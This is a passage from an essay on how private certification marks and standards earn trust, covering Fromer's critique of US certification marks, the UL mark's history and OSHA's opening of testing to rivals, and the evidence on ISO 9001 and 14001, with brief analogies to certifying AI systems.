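Fromer mainly criticises the American filing rule because it lets applicants describe their criteria in very general terms, which Fromer argues leaves them free to favour some businesses and exclude others. The registration for the Orthodox Union's kosher mark, for example, states little more than that the union's rabbis have supervised production. In 2012 a Manhattan restaurant called Jezebel applied for the mark. The Orthodox Union had no objection to the food, but it would not certify a restaurant named after a wicked biblical queen. The owners renamed it JSoho and got the certificate. The restaurant closed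 within a year, though it had also changed chefs and received mixed reviews.

Fromer's evidence on film ratings is broader. In the 1980s the MPAA gave *Henry: Portrait of a Serial Killer* an X rating, which kept a film out of most cinemas. Its independent producer complained that equally violent films had received an R. Waguespack and Sorenson later compared MPAA ratings with those of a website that scores sex, violence and profanity for parents. Among films in the middle of the range, those from major studios were 24.2% less likely to get an R than independent ones. Adjusting for the independents' more controversial content reduced the gap to 7.1%. That looks like favouritism towards the MPAA's own members, though Fromer acknowledges that big studios may just be better at arguing their case.

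Even precise criteria can change. Swiss law and the watch industry's federation required Swiss components to make up at least 50% of the value of a "Swiss made" watch's movement. The figure later rose to 60% under pressure from watchmakers who wanted stricter rules. Smaller firms that relied on imported parts feared losing the label. The American registration says only that the watches come from Switzerland, so it covers either figure. When a manufacturer challenged other parts of the criteria, the Trademark Trial and Appeal Board said it did not matter whether anyone liked them, as long as the owner offered the mark to everyone who met them.

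This seems to contradict Rubin, who thinks the Act restricts certifiers too much because an owner cannot materially alter its registered statement. But that restriction covers only what the owner registered. A state that registered detailed criteria may be stuck with them, while an owner that registered one vague sentence can rewrite all the criteria behind it. Careful certifiers register vague statements too. UL's registrations state only that samples of the goods meet UL's safety standards.

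Fromer proposes procedural rules instead of fixed criteria. Certifiers would, for example, have to publish the full test, invite comments before changing it, give reasons for their decisions, hear appeals and submit to random government audits. The US government's detailed criteria for organic food, by contrast, took over a decade to write, and critics soon called them outdated. An AI certifier would have a stronger case for flexibility than a food certifier, since it has to respond to new kinds of attack.

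*What is a certification mark?* (2017), a reply on Lisa Larrimore Ouellette's law blog Written Description, objected that three case studies cannot prove the thesis, and that it is odd to heavily regulate private certifiers when their purpose is to spare the government that work. It also suggested letting sellers vouch for themselves, because customers can abandon a dishonest brand, whereas a certifier mostly collects fees and does not bear the loss when a certificate misleads someone.

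The first objection is fair, although the film study covers much more than one dispute. Self-certification is a poor fit for safety procedures because buyers often will not learn soon enough that a seller lied. The post itself makes an exception for products such as food and drugs, where mistakes could seriously harm people and the government may need to set the rules. Advanced AI systems could plausibly qualify for the same exception.

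The EU's stricter filing rules address part of Fromer's complaint, and EUIPO enforces them. Fieldfisher's *EU certification marks*, a law firm's review of early applications, found that inadequate regulations of use were the most common reason for refusal. But EUIPO lets applicants describe the certified characteristics in general terms and link to technical documents, which leaves some room for vagueness. Neither system requires certifiers to publish the reasons for individual decisions.

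### Who may read an open standard?

Publishing an open standard does not require a certification mark, and the owner's main legal right is copyright in the text. Copyright protects the wording but not the method it describes. A company can therefore follow ISO/IEC 42001 without ISO's permission, but it has to buy the document to read it. AIUC-1, by contrast, is free to read. Standards bodies say they need the income from sales to pay for their work.

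Charging for a text is harder to defend when a law requires people to follow it. American regulators often adopt a private standard by naming it in a rule instead of copying it out. Public.Resource.Org, a non-profit that puts legal texts online, posted many such standards without permission. Three standards bodies sued, including ASTM International, which writes standards for materials and products. In *ASTM v. Public.Resource.Org* (2023), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled that non-commercial posting of standards adopted into law was fair use, an exception to copyright. Public.Resource.Org had been posting standards for about fifteen years, and the standards bodies had produced no economic analysis showing that this hurt their sales. The ruling did not take away their copyright. In October 2024 a federal court in Pennsylvania refused to order UpCodes, a for-profit website for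 building codes, to take down ASTM standards while a similar case went on.

The EU's Court of Justice reached a comparable result on different grounds in March 2024, in case C-588/21 P. Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, an Irish group, had asked the European Commission for four standards on toy safety and nickel release. These were harmonised standards, meaning that the Commission had requested them and that products following them are presumed to meet EU law. The court held that such standards form part of EU law, so there was an overriding public interest in letting people read them. It did not decide whether copyright could protect them. ISO and its sister body, the International Electrotechnical Commission, later sued the European Commission over the release of standards based on their texts.

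The EU ruling could give the public free access to harmonised standards that support the EU's AI Act. Neither ruling applies to purely voluntary standards that no law has adopted, so ISO can keep charging for those.

### When competitors write the rules

Open committees create a different risk, because the people who understand a product best often work for companies that sell it. In an early example that Fromer describes, the US Supreme Court ruled in 1961 that the American Gas Association and some of its members could be liable under the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, for denying a gas burner their seal of approval. The burner's maker claimed that the tests were not objective and that its competitors in the association had influenced them.

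*American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982) arose from a letter asking the society (ASME) to interpret its boiler safety code, which most US states had written into law. McDonnell & Miller dominated the market for devices that cut off a boiler's fuel when the water runs low. Hydrolevel, a small rival, sold one with a time delay and in 1971 won over an important customer. A vice president of McDonnell & Miller was also vice chairman of the ASME subcommittee that interpreted this part of the code. He and colleagues met the subcommittee's chairman and planned a letter asking ASME whether a time delay was acceptable. ASME passed the letter to the same chairman, who drafted an unfavourable reply that ASME sent on its letterhead. McDonnell & Miller's sales staff then used the reply to tell customers that Hydrolevel's device violated the code.

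ASME argued that it had gained nothing and had not approved the scheme. The Supreme Court held it liable anyway, because its volunteers had acted with its apparent authority and ASME was best placed to stop such abuses. A plaintiff who wins an antitrust case can collect three times their loss, a much stronger remedy than the cancellation of a mark. Standards bodies therefore have good reason to keep members out of decisions about their own competitors.

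*Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988) arose from a vote on whether the National Electrical Code, which many state and local governments adopt, should approve plastic conduit for use in buildings. Indian Head, which made plastic conduit, wanted the approval. An expert panel had agreed, but the members of the National Fire Protection Association, which publishes the code, still had to vote at their 1980 annual meeting. Steel conduit makers, including Allied Tube, recruited 230 people to join the association and attend, and spent over $100,000 on their fees and expenses. The proposal failed by 394 votes to 390. The steel companies had broken none of the association's rules, and they claimed the protection that American law gives to lobbying the government. The Supreme Court refused it because the association was a private body that included people with financial interests in the outcome.

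An AI standards committee that includes developers' staff could face claims like these if it wrote a rule that shut out a competitor's method without good technical reasons. Open membership alone would not protect it, since anyone could join the fire association and the steel companies took advantage of that.

Both cases concerned a rival shut out of the market. If the members of an AI committee agreed on a standard that was too easy, every developer could pass, and none would have lost sales to sue over. Customers might sue if they could prove that the developers had conspired not to compete on safety, but they would first have to discover that the standard was weak.

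## How did the UL mark earn trust, and what happened when rivals were let in?

Companies that agree on a weak standard may hide its weakness from their customers for years, but it is harder to hide from whoever pays for the damage. In American cities of the 1890s, fire insurers often paid for it, and they backed the laboratory behind the UL mark, the country's best-known safety mark.

Insurers considered refusing to cover the 1893 World's Fair in Chicago, where miles of electrical wire ran beneath buildings faced with plaster and jute. They sent for William Henry Merrill, a young electrical inspector from Boston, and wrote the policies partly because of his inspections. In 1894 Merrill opened a testing bureau above a fire insurance patrol station, with backing from fire insurers and some makers of electrical equipment. Underwriters Laboratories' authorised history, *Engineering Progress*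 (2016), is admiring but also records some failures.

The National Board of Fire Underwriters, the insurers' national association, began contributing, and in 1895 the bureau, which later became Underwriters Laboratories (UL), completed 75 tests on a budget of $3,000. UL's charter let it make contracts with manufacturers about recommending their products to insurers, so its verdicts were mainly for insurers rather than shoppers.

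### Why insurers made good backers

An insurer can notice a bad product when its owners cannot. Suppose a brand of heater has a 1 in 1,000 chance of starting a fire each year (the figures here are illustrative). A family that keeps one for twenty years has a 98% chance of never having a fire, and will probably recommend it to the neighbours. An insurer that covers 100,000 homes with that heater will pay for about 100 fires a year. If a rival brand causes ten fires in the same number of homes, and the insurer records which brand caused each fire, it will see the difference within a year.

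The insurer also loses money on the bad heater. If each fire costs $5,000, every 1,000 heaters cost their insurers $5,000 a year, so a laboratory that passed the heater to earn an extra $500 would cost its backers ten times that each year. In the honesty condition, a laboratory that answers to insurers probably has a negative g (its gain from a lax pass) and, because the insurers see the claims, a higher p (the chance of exposure) than usual.

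Insurers do not always want less risk, since they can charge more for covering it. But fires in this period could destroy whole districts at once, and losses on that scale threatened insurers with bankruptcy. The Chicago fire of 1871 burned more than 17,500 buildings. Each insurer had little reason to pay for tests that would help its competitors just as much, and funding the laboratory through the National Board avoided this problem.

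Merrill also gave outsiders a formal say in the results. UL released a report only after a council of experts, many of them insurance underwriters, had approved it. In a 1914 speech reprinted in Schulte's *Fire Protection History-Part 91* (2012), Merrill said that people with long field experience with a product draw the soundest conclusions from laboratory data. The council then had 22 members, including the director of the federal Bureau of Standards.

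### Checking the factory as well as the sample

In December 1903 a light set fire to scenery at Chicago's Iroquois Theatre, and more than 600 people died. The theatre's fire extinguishers were five-cent tin tubes holding ten cents' worth of baking soda, and had sold for $3. An operator tried one on the flames when a little water could still have put them out. UL Research Institutes' *Lessons Learned From Chicago’s Tragic Iroquois Theatre Fire* lists the disaster among the inspirations for the UL label, which Merrill introduced in 1906. By 1923 more than six million extinguishers carried the label.

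A laboratory report covers only the samples that the manufacturer sends in. Merrill told the 1914 audience that "a laboratory test of a sample ware is, of itself, insufficient", and called the opposite view a fallacy that was unjust to both makers and users. A manufacturer could submit a carefully made sample and then switch to cheaper materials. Honest competitors would then have to cut quality to match the price, which is how Akerlof's market for used cars collapses.

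After the council approved a sample, UL sent an inspector to the factory to check the first batch, using a handbook written for that product, and to keep visiting afterwards. UL's labels went only on goods that matched the approved sample. By 1914 inspectors were visiting about 1,000 factories in some 100 industries, as often as daily where necessary, and 60% of UL's work took place outside its laboratories. In some industries UL also collected labelled products that customers had been using for months or years, retested them and compiled monthly comparisons of the defects. This could reveal faults that develop with age, which a factory inspector would miss.

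At first the insurers paid part of the laboratory's costs. In 1917 UL separated its finances from the National Board and charged manufacturers for product evaluations. The insurers had been nervous about lawsuits from manufacturers, including disputes over wire and hose. Merrill wanted UL to be free of what some outsiders saw as the Board's agenda, and complained that the Board exaggerated its contribution in its publicity.

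Manufacturers paid UL to test their products, much as bond issuers pay credit rating agencies. Unlike the agencies, UL charged its fee whether the product passed or failed. UL also took pride in not acting as a consulting engineer for products that failed. A laboratory that sells repairs has a motive to find faults and then to approve its own work.

About half of the products submitted to UL in this period passed. That rate alone doesn't prove much, since a certifier that approved products at random could also pass half. But together with the fee rule, it suggests that UL was willing to disappoint the people who paid it.

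A certifier paid a flat fee earns the same whether or not a product passes, but it may still worry that an unhappy client will take its next product elsewhere. UL's clients had few other places to go. Insurers also continued to help run UL after they stopped funding it. A. G. Dugan, a manager at the Hartford Fire Insurance Company, chaired UL's board from 1921 to 1938.

Manufacturers wanted the label, and its use grew enormously. The figures below come from Merrill's speech, UL's history and, for 1987, the Midwest court case.

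| Year | UL labels or marks |
|---|---|
| First year of the service | A few thousand |
| 1912 | 30 million |
| 1913 | 40 million |
| 1915 | 50 million |
| 1923 | 50 million a month |
| 1987 | Over 9 billion |
| 1997 | 14 billion |
| 2016 | 22 billion |

With so many labels in circulation, forgers had a reason to copy them. UL added holograms in 1993 and began training American customs officers to spot fakes in 1995. Customs seized more than two million products in this effort in 1997. According to UL's history, counterfeits made up less than a hundredth of one percent of that year's marks. That would be fewer than 1.4 million, which the seizures alone seem to exceed.

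### What the mark missed

UL's first official report, in March 1894, was on an asbestos paper whose maker claimed that it was fireproof and did not absorb moisture. Merrill correctly found that it was fireproof, but he also found that it absorbed moisture and was no good as an insulator. According to Underwriters Laboratories, its work and that of other fire experts then helped to make asbestos popular in houses and schools.

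Asbestos fibres later proved deadly to people who inhaled them. The history argues that asbestos also saved many lives by resisting fire, which may be true, but a homeowner who trusted the experts would not have known about the danger. Fire insurers were best placed to correct UL, but they paid for burned buildings and not for lung disease, so they had no claims records that would have warned them. An insurer is a useful backer for a mark only on the harms it covers. The insurers now starting to cover AI agents may learn a lot about leaked customer records but very little about a catastrophe that their policies exclude.

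UL's other notable failure involved Stab-Lok circuit breakers. A circuit breaker cuts off the power before too much current overheats a wire. Federal Pacific Electric sold Stab-Lok breakers with UL labels for decades, and they went into millions of American homes. In June 1980 Reliance Electric, which had recently bought the company, reported that many of the breakers did not fully comply with UL's requirements. The Consumer Product Safety Commission (1983), the federal regulator, confirmed through its own testing that the breakers failed some of UL's calibration tests.

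Federal Pacific, the manufacturer, seems to have deceived UL. Reliance said in a 1982 SEC filing that Federal Pacific had won UL's approval through "deceptive and improper practices", according to LegalReader's *Controversial Circuit Breakers Still in Millions of Homes* (2018). A New Jersey court later found that Federal Pacific had committed fraud by claiming that the breakers met UL test requirements, according to the engineer Jesse Aronstein in InspectAPedia's *Hazardous FPE Circuit Breakers and Panels* (2007).

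UL had little competition at the time, so low profits cannot explain the lapse. The honesty condition is about a certifier's motives, and even a well-meaning certifier can be fooled by a client who cheats on the tests. UL needed a better way to catch cheating, such as buying breakers from shops and testing them without telling the manufacturer.

Even after the defect became public, nobody could say how much harm it had done. The Commission closed its investigation in 1983 because the data did not establish a serious risk of injury, and its staff estimated that gathering enough data would cost several million dollars. Aronstein later argued that the breakers do cause fires and that owners should replace them. The harm is hard to measure partly because a bad breaker fails to prevent a fire rather than starting one, and an investigator may blame the overloaded wire or the appliance at the end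 of it. AI safeguards are similar, since a filter that fails to block a dangerous request may leave less obvious evidence than the person who made the request.

### How a small laboratory opened the market

For most of UL's history, manufacturers chose its mark because insurers and customers trusted it. After 1970, federal rules also pushed them towards it. Congress created the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) in 1970, and the agency soon decided that electrical equipment in workplaces was acceptable if a "Nationally Recognized Testing Laboratory" had certified it. The rule named UL and Factory Mutual, a laboratory with ties to a group of insurers, as examples. Other laboratories could qualify in principle, but OSHA had no procedure for deciding whether they did.

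Leonard Frier, a self-taught engineer, ran MET Laboratories, a small Baltimore firm, and wanted to certify products. Compliance Engineering Magazine's *Lenny and Goliath* (1995) follows the dispute from MET's side. OSHA published a procedure in 1973, then moved to revoke it after more than 130 comments, many of them critical. MET applied for recognition in May 1974 and made no progress. The Federal Trade Commission complained twice in the 1970s that the rules kept out competent laboratories, and OSHA replied that it had no interest in limiting competition.

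MET sued OSHA in 1982. OSHA settled the following year and promised a new rule by March 1984. It admitted that its regulations had created an "OSHA-sponsored equipment testing duopoly", and possibly a monopoly for equipment that only one of the two laboratories tested. OSHA missed the deadline, and MET sued again in 1987. The judge, by then openly irritated, ordered OSHA to finish the rule within 120 days. OSHA issued it in April 1988, and MET won recognition the next year, about fifteen years after first applying.

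The 1988 rule let any laboratory apply. OSHA's *NRTL Program Policies, Procedures, and Guidelines* (1999) describes the requirements. An applicant must have the equipment, staff and written procedures to test against the relevant standard, and it must carry out follow-up inspections of production. It must also be completely independent of the companies that make, sell or use the certified equipment, and have a proper way of handling complaints and disputes. OSHA's assessors visit for two or three days, and OSHA publishes its preliminary decision for public comment. Recognition lasts five years and covers only the sites and test standards that OSHA has approved.

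American electrical safety moved from a mark controlled by one organisation to something closer to an open standard with many certifiers. The laboratories compete under their own marks but test against common published standards, many written by UL. UL's history includes the complaint that rivals could now profit from standards UL had spent decades developing. Since the late 1990s, UL has also involved panels of outside experts from the earliest stages of drafting.

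One condition of MET's recognition barred it from running any certification programme that accepted registration under ISO 9000, the family of quality-management standards that includes ISO 9001, in place of factory inspections. Inspectors check the goods, which a management-system certificate does not cover. An AI buyer could similarly distinguish a certificate for a company's risk management from a test of its current model.

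### What happened to prices, speed and market share

By 1995 more than ten laboratories had OSHA's recognition. Compliance Engineering Magazine reported that manufacturers could now get competing quotes, that costs had come down and that waiting times had improved dramatically. It gave no figures and plainly sided with Frier. But UL's own history supports the claim about service, admitting that UL fell short on customer service in the 1980s and 1990s and crediting new competitors with pushing it to improve. Keith Williams, who became UL's president in 2005, said UL had become "like a government service in some ways" while its rivals were more flexible and commercial.

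Market share moved much more slowly. Seven years after the rule, UL still had at least 80% of the market for certifying electrical appliances and similar equipment, and well over 90% of the market for certifying components. A UL programme that approved finished products faster if they were built from UL-certified parts helps explain the component figure. A component maker would choose the mark that most of its customers' products carried.

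UL also kept other advantages. OSHA had recognised UL and Factory Mutual for five years without making them meet the new requirements. MET could certify only against a few dozen standards and only from its Baltimore site, and OSHA took months or years to approve each addition, while UL could adopt a new standard or open a laboratory in Hong Kong without OSHA's approval. In July 1993, four days before the five years ran out, OSHA announced that the arrangement might continue indefinitely. MET sued for a third time in 1994 and won again. OSHA finally recognised UL under the ordinary procedure in June 1995.

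Private buyers also had preferences. Lowe's, a large chain of hardware stores, made UL its preferred certification agency in 2003. OSHA had declared the marks legally equivalent, but it couldn't make a retailer treat them that way. Hörner argues that customers discipline a certifier by moving to a competitor, but they can also stay with the name they know, and a newcomer with equally good tests may take decades to catch up.

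Lizzeri's prediction that competition would bring fuller disclosure doesn't seem to have come true here, since the laboratories still mostly report pass or fail. The OSHA rule may be one reason, because an employer who needs certified equipment to comply gains nothing from a more detailed certificate.

### Did the checks get weaker?

Strausz's model implies that lower profits should make certifiers more lenient. The ideal test would compare pass rates before and after 1988, or the failure rates of products with different marks. The closest evidence in the MET dispute is about who did the testing.

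By the early 1990s UL had programmes that let customers do some of its work. Under one, UL could accept test data from manufacturers. Under another, a customer could run tests, analyse the results and prepare UL-style reports. A UL press release said that one client now handled "a significant portion of the compliance evaluation process internally". MET thought these arrangements conflicted with the requirement for independent testing. An OSHA auditor privately wrote that some of the programmes appeared to go beyond OSHA's interpretation of its own rule.

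OSHA could hardly withdraw its recognition of UL, whose certificates affected billions of dollars of commerce. In March 1995 it instead issued a new interpretation that let laboratories rely on tests done by others, including manufacturers, if the laboratories kept control of the certification decision. Manufacturers still could not certify their own products. The magazine said OSHA had changed the rules to suit UL, while OSHA said the 1988 rule had always been meant to let established testing systems continue. The new interpretation gave the rivals UL's freedoms instead of imposing the rivals' limits on UL.

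UL introduced these programmes while it still had most of the market and its competitors were tiny, so a race to the bottom caused by competition is too simple an explanation. A good manufacturer's laboratory, properly audited, may also test its products better than an outsider could. The dispute better illustrates the limits of accreditation. An accreditor that arrives after one certifier already dominates the market has little power over it, because it cannot credibly threaten to expel that certifier. The same could happen in AI if one private certificate becomes a routine condition of sale before an outside body has examined its owner.

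The magazine's only remark on safety is that there was no proof that any of UL's programmes had endangered workers or the public. This carries some weight in an article so friendly to UL's opponent. But a lack of proof can be weak reassurance, since the regulator also found no proof of serious danger from Stab-Lok breakers after investigating them for two years, though it knew they were defective.

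Complaints about UL continued after rivals entered the market. In the 1990s critics accused it of being too close to its clients and too slow to investigate problems, and questioned the safety of some UL-certified halogen lamps, fire sprinklers, smoke detectors and toasters. UL retested the products with its critics' help and, by its own account, revised its recommendations. The faults could have come from work rushed under competition or from older habits that competition exposed. Separating these explanations would require comparing products certified by UL and by its rivals over several decades, while controlling for better building codes, more imports and the spread of smoke alarms.

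Competition also changed UL internally. In 2001 Loring Knoblauch became its first president from outside the organisation, and the board ordered him to respond to the newer laboratories. Over three years UL cut 2,400 people and hired 2,500, and by 2004 nearly half its staff had been there for less than four years. It also hired 400 customer-service agents, largely separating engineers from the clients they had long dealt with. Revenue and global market share grew, but UL lost so much expertise that it had to rehire some of the people it had laid off. A certifier's staff know which tricks manufacturers have tried before, and it can easily lose that knowledge when it cuts costs, without any immediate effect on pass rates or fees.

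### UL buys its old challenger

In April 2011 UL's board voted to split the organisation to gain easier access to capital and more flexibility. The nonprofit parent kept standards development, research and public education. In 2012 a new for-profit company, wholly owned by the nonprofit, took over testing, inspection and certification. Williams acknowledged that people are naturally suspicious of such conversions, because directors and officers have often made a lot of money from them, but pointed out that the nonprofit would own every share.

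UL's for-profit company, now called UL Solutions, listed on the New York Stock Exchange in 2024, though the nonprofit standards body, UL Standards & Engagement, is still its majority owner. In November 2026 UL Solutions agreed to buy back $130 million of its shares from that body, according to a regulatory filing cited in secwatch.observer's *UL Solutions to acquire Worldly Holdings for $350M* (2026).

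The people who write UL's standards no longer work for UL Solutions, the company that sells tests against them. But the standards body owns a large share of UL Solutions, so it gains when that company prospers, and it has no such stake in the competing laboratories that use the same standards. As a nonprofit with a public-safety mission, it may be a more patient owner than ordinary investors, which by the honesty condition should make UL Solutions less tempted by a quick profit. The shareholding also gives it a reason to avoid rules that would embarrass its own certifier. The same arrangement applies to UL 3115, UL's document for evaluating products with AI in them.

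In April 2026 UL Solutions agreed to buy MET Laboratories, the electrical testing business of the European laboratory group Eurofins, for about €575 million. The deal included the MET certification mark. According to Eurofins (2026), Frier's one-man firm had grown to about 1,300 staff and expected revenue of more than €180 million in 2026. UL Solutions (2026) announced in October that it had completed the purchase.

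This deal is only weak evidence of the drift back towards a single certifier that Strausz's model would lead us to expect. UL Solutions said it made the deal mainly to expand in Europe and Asia, and more than fifteen laboratories had OSHA's recognition in 2017, so manufacturers still have alternatives. But a manufacturer unhappy with UL can no longer punish it by moving to MET, and a shopper who sees the two marks on two appliances could easily assume that they come from competing companies.

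## Did ISO management standards spread good practice or only certificates?

A manufacturer that wants the UL or MET mark has to send its product to a laboratory, whereas one that wants an ISO 9001 certificate has to show an auditor how it runs its business. ISO 9001 requires a company to write down its procedures, follow them, audit itself regularly and fix the causes of the faults it finds, which ISO calls corrective action. If a drill keeps making holes in the wrong place, for example, the company should record the fault, find the cause, change the procedure and check later that the change worked.

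The standard sets no level of quality. A company can hold a certificate while making umbrellas that last one season, as long as it promised customers one season and the umbrellas reliably last that long.

ISO 14001, which ISO launched in 1996, takes the same approach to pollution. Potoski and Prakash explain in *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* that a site must review its environmental practices, carry out a plan for managing them, assign responsibilities and have a way to correct problems. It doesn't have to pollute less than its neighbours. A site with a poor legal record can join if it commits to obeying environmental law, without showing that its record has improved. ISO strongly encourages outside audits but lets a company audit itself and declare that it conforms. A trade commentary, Trellis' *ISO 14001 certification still relevant*, concludes that having such a system "in no way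 guarantees" a commitment to better environmental performance.

ISO management standards don't set performance levels, partly because no single pollution limit would suit both a brewery and a steelworks. Both can, however, keep records and look for the causes of their spills. A management standard can therefore spread across industries, and ISO/IEC 42001 extends the method to AI.

### Counting the certificates

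ISO's annual survey depends on what certifiers report. The table combines figures from ISO (2017), a later ISO note on the 2020 survey, and GlobalSTD's *ISO Survey 2024* (2025), a summary of the latest results.

| Year | Valid ISO 9001 certificates | Valid ISO 14001 certificates |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 1,034,180 | 319,496 |
| 2016 | 1,106,356 | 346,189 |
| 2020 | 916,842 | 348,218 |
| 2024 | 1,474,118 | 676,232 |

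ISO 9001 certificates covered about 2.3 million sites in 2024, though one certificate can cover several. No private safety mark described so far comes close to that number.

The trend is much less certain than the scale. ISO 9001 had 837,978 certificates in the 2023 survey, so the 2024 total implies growth of 76% in one year, after a period of apparent decline. Companies are unlikely to have certified that quickly, and most of the jump is probably due to a change in counting. The 2024 figures came from a central online database of certificates, while the older surveys relied on numbers from each certifier. ISO had already warned that its totals fluctuate with the number of certifiers that take part and what they report.

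The survey also leaves out certificates from certifiers that no accreditation body has examined. It counts valid certificates rather than applications, so it can't show how many companies tried and failed, and a large number of passes means little without that figure.

### Why companies sign up

Many companies get certified because a customer requires it. Ford was requiring its suppliers to hold ISO 14001 certificates by the early 2000s. Suppose 40 manufacturers all buy from the same 500 suppliers. If each manufacturer inspected every supplier, they would carry out 20,000 inspections, but if they all accept the same certificate, 500 audits are enough. A supplier can hire a nearby certifier, and a foreign manufacturer will recognise the result because it knows the standard. The supplier may then ask its own suppliers for certificates, so the standard spreads down the supply chain without a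 government requiring it. A checklist owned by one manufacturer would probably not spread as far, since the others would be reluctant to depend on a competitor.

Certification also helps suppliers. *The effects of cooperation in accreditation on international trade* (2018) describes ISO 9000 certificates as a way for companies to signal quality that customers can't easily observe, and such signals as especially important for developing countries. A factory unknown to foreign buyers can gain some credibility from the standard's reputation.

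In a 2025 survey of 861 users of standards, described in CEN-CENELEC's *IFAN publishes full report of International Standards Users Survey 2025*, respondents gave quality and safety as their main reasons for adopting standards, while regulation and suppliers' requirements helped justify using them day to day. Small firms and European organisations dominated the responses, and people who answer a survey about standards probably like them more than most.

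Potoski and Prakash cite estimates that setting up an ISO 14001 system and having it audited costs $25,000 to more than $100,000 per site, and an official at the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) told them that large sites spent about $1 million. In return, certified firms get the reputation that comes with the name. One plant manager flew an ISO 14001 flag. A Wisconsin regulator called the standard the "gold standard" of its kind, but said that few regulators would give certified plants an "auto pass".

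In a separate study of why adoption differed between countries, Potoski and Prakash say that multinational companies promoted ISO 14001 and helped to write it. American companies were still slow to adopt it. In 2001 the United States had 1,645 of the world's roughly 36,000 certified sites, less than 5%. Delmas and Montes-Sancho (2011) cite earlier research in which both governments and large companies could help or hinder the spread of a management standard. They argue that most of this research treats government pressure too simply, as a single coercive force.

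American plants may have been deterred from joining because an auditor might record a violation that a regulator could then punish. About 25 states protected companies that found violations in their own audits and promptly disclosed and corrected them. But Potoski and Prakash found that plants in those states were not significantly more likely to join. Plants were more likely to join if the government inspected them often or if their state had stricter rules on hazardous air pollutants. AI developers may also worry about letting an auditor record a model's failures, and this evidence suggests that the prospect of government inspections might do more to persuade them than a promise of leniency.

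### Do certified plants break fewer rules?

Potoski and Prakash used EPA records, which neither the plants nor their certifiers controlled, to test whether certification changes behaviour. Their sample was 3,709 American plants classed as major sources of air pollution, 151 of which held ISO 14001 certificates by December 2001. For each plant, they calculated the share of months in 2000 and 2001 when regulators listed it as out of compliance with clean air rules.

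Certified plants were out of compliance 11.4% of the time and the others 12.5%, a gap of about four days a year. (The paper also gives 11.4% as the average for the whole sample. That is impossible if 96% of the plants averaged 12.5%, so one of the figures must be off.)

This comparison could mislead in either direction, since plants choose whether to certify. Potoski and Prakash therefore first estimated how likely each plant was to certify, based on factors such as its size, emissions, past compliance, inspections and neighbourhood. They then compared the plants' compliance, adjusting for that likelihood and for each plant's earlier record. They estimated that certification cut the time plants spent out of compliance by 7.7 percentage points, or about 25 days a year. The standard error is large, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 4 to 52 days.

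The adjusted effect is seven times the raw gap. Both can be right only if the certified plants would have been out of compliance about 19% of the time without certification, much more than the other plants. That may be true, because the plants with the best records were not the most likely to certify. Plants that had always complied and plants that had never complied each had about a 1% chance of certifying, while plants that had broken the rules about half the time had a 1.8% chance. A plant with a middling record may have the most to gain from a better reputation.

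But some of the adjustment is for differences between plants that no record captures, and that part relies on assumptions. One is that a plant's emissions affect its compliance only by making it more likely to get certified. This may be wrong, because a plant that emits more may also have more equipment that has to meet the rules. Potoski and Prakash say their results do not depend on this assumption, but without it they have to assume a particular statistical distribution for the unrecorded factors. Their simpler methods also favoured certified plants, so the direction of the effect is more convincing than its size.

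They suggest that a documented system may help plants that break rules out of ignorance, and that an outside auditor may make it harder to break them on purpose, but they admit that they have no direct evidence for either. When they looked only at plants with perfect earlier records, the effect fell to 6.5 points. They take this as a sign that weaker plants benefit more, but the difference is well within the margin of error.

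They also don't claim that ISO 14001 would have worked under weaker laws. The certified plants were getting better at obeying detailed rules that government inspectors enforced. A company that adopts an AI management standard where the law demands little of it would have fewer outside rules to measure itself against and would largely choose its own targets.

Studies of pollution itself are less consistent. Prakash and Potoski's later book, *The Voluntary Environmentalists*, found that ISO 14001 members on average pollute less as well as comply better. Later work cites King, Lenox and Terlaak's *The Strategic Use of Decentralized Institutions* (2005) as finding no environmental gain from certification. Responsible Care, a similar management programme run by the American chemical industry's trade association for its members, also appears not to have reduced their emissions, according to a 2000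 study by King and Lenox. The association could expel members that persistently fell short, so the power to withdraw a name is evidently not enough to change how the companies using it behave.

### Better firms, or firms made better?

Certified firms could do better than others for any of three reasons. Certification may improve them, better firms may be more likely to certify, or certification may bring in customers who insist on a certificate without changing anything inside the firm.

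Comparing firms at a single time can't show whether certification came before better performance. *Shedding Light on Causation between ISO 9000 and Improved Business Performance* (2006) reviewed 20 papers and sorted them into descriptive studies with no information on their statistical validity, snapshots of firms at one time, and studies that followed firms from before certification to after it. Only the last kind could show which came first. Even these studies need a good comparison group, because firms often change for other reasons in the years when they seek a certificate.

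Levine and Toffel (2010), in *Quality Management and Job Quality*, studied nearly 1,000 California companies, matching those that had adopted ISO 9001 with similar ones that had not. The adopters were much less likely to go out of business afterwards, and among the survivors, adopters grew faster. Injury rates at the adopters fell slightly, but total injury costs did not fall.

The survival result is striking, but selection could produce it. A company that expects to close within a year will not spend months preparing for an audit, while a company that seeks a certificate at its biggest customer's request already has a large customer. Matching on past size and growth can't fully remove such differences, because managers know things about their firm's future that no database contains. The injury figures are harder to explain as a result of winning customers, and they show only a small change.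 But injury rates are a demanding test of ISO 9001, because worker safety isn't its purpose.

Terlaak and King (2006) followed American factories over eleven years and found that certified ones grew faster after certification, but that operational improvements did not explain the growth. The effect was larger where buyers had more trouble learning about suppliers. The certificate may therefore have helped good factories sell, as Akerlof hoped a credible sign of quality would, without necessarily making them better.

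*ISO 14001 and greenhouse gas emissions* (2026), from Estonia's standards body, EVS, reports preliminary country-level research by the Standards Council of Canada. In data covering more than two decades, a 1% rise in ISO 14001 certificates goes with a 0.14% fall in greenhouse gas emissions per unit of GDP. This is only an association, and both organisations promote standards. Countries that modernise their factories tend to gain certificates and use energy more efficiently, and either could happen without the other.

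The certificate counts are another problem. The number of ISO 14001 certificates rose by 94% between the 2020 and 2024 surveys, but some of those certificates probably existed all along and went uncounted. If certificates caused the reductions at the reported rate, the recorded rise alone would have cut emissions per unit of GDP by about 9%.

### The same certificate for different practice

Averages can also hide differences among certified firms. Aravind and Christmann (2011), as described in Ferron Vilchez's 2016 study of symbolic adoption of ISO 14001, found no significant difference overall between certified and uncertified sites. But sites that had implemented the standard well outperformed uncertified ones, while firms that had put little time or money into maintaining their environmental systems performed no better than firms without a certificate.

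Suppose, as an illustration, that 40% of certified plants take the standard seriously and cut their pollution by 10%, while the rest change nothing. The average reduction would be 4%, which a study could easily miss amid normal variation in production. Critics could cite the plants that didn't change as evidence that the standard doesn't work, and supporters could cite the ones that improved as evidence that it does. A buyer couldn't tell from the certificate which kind of plant they were dealing with, because both kinds hold the same one.

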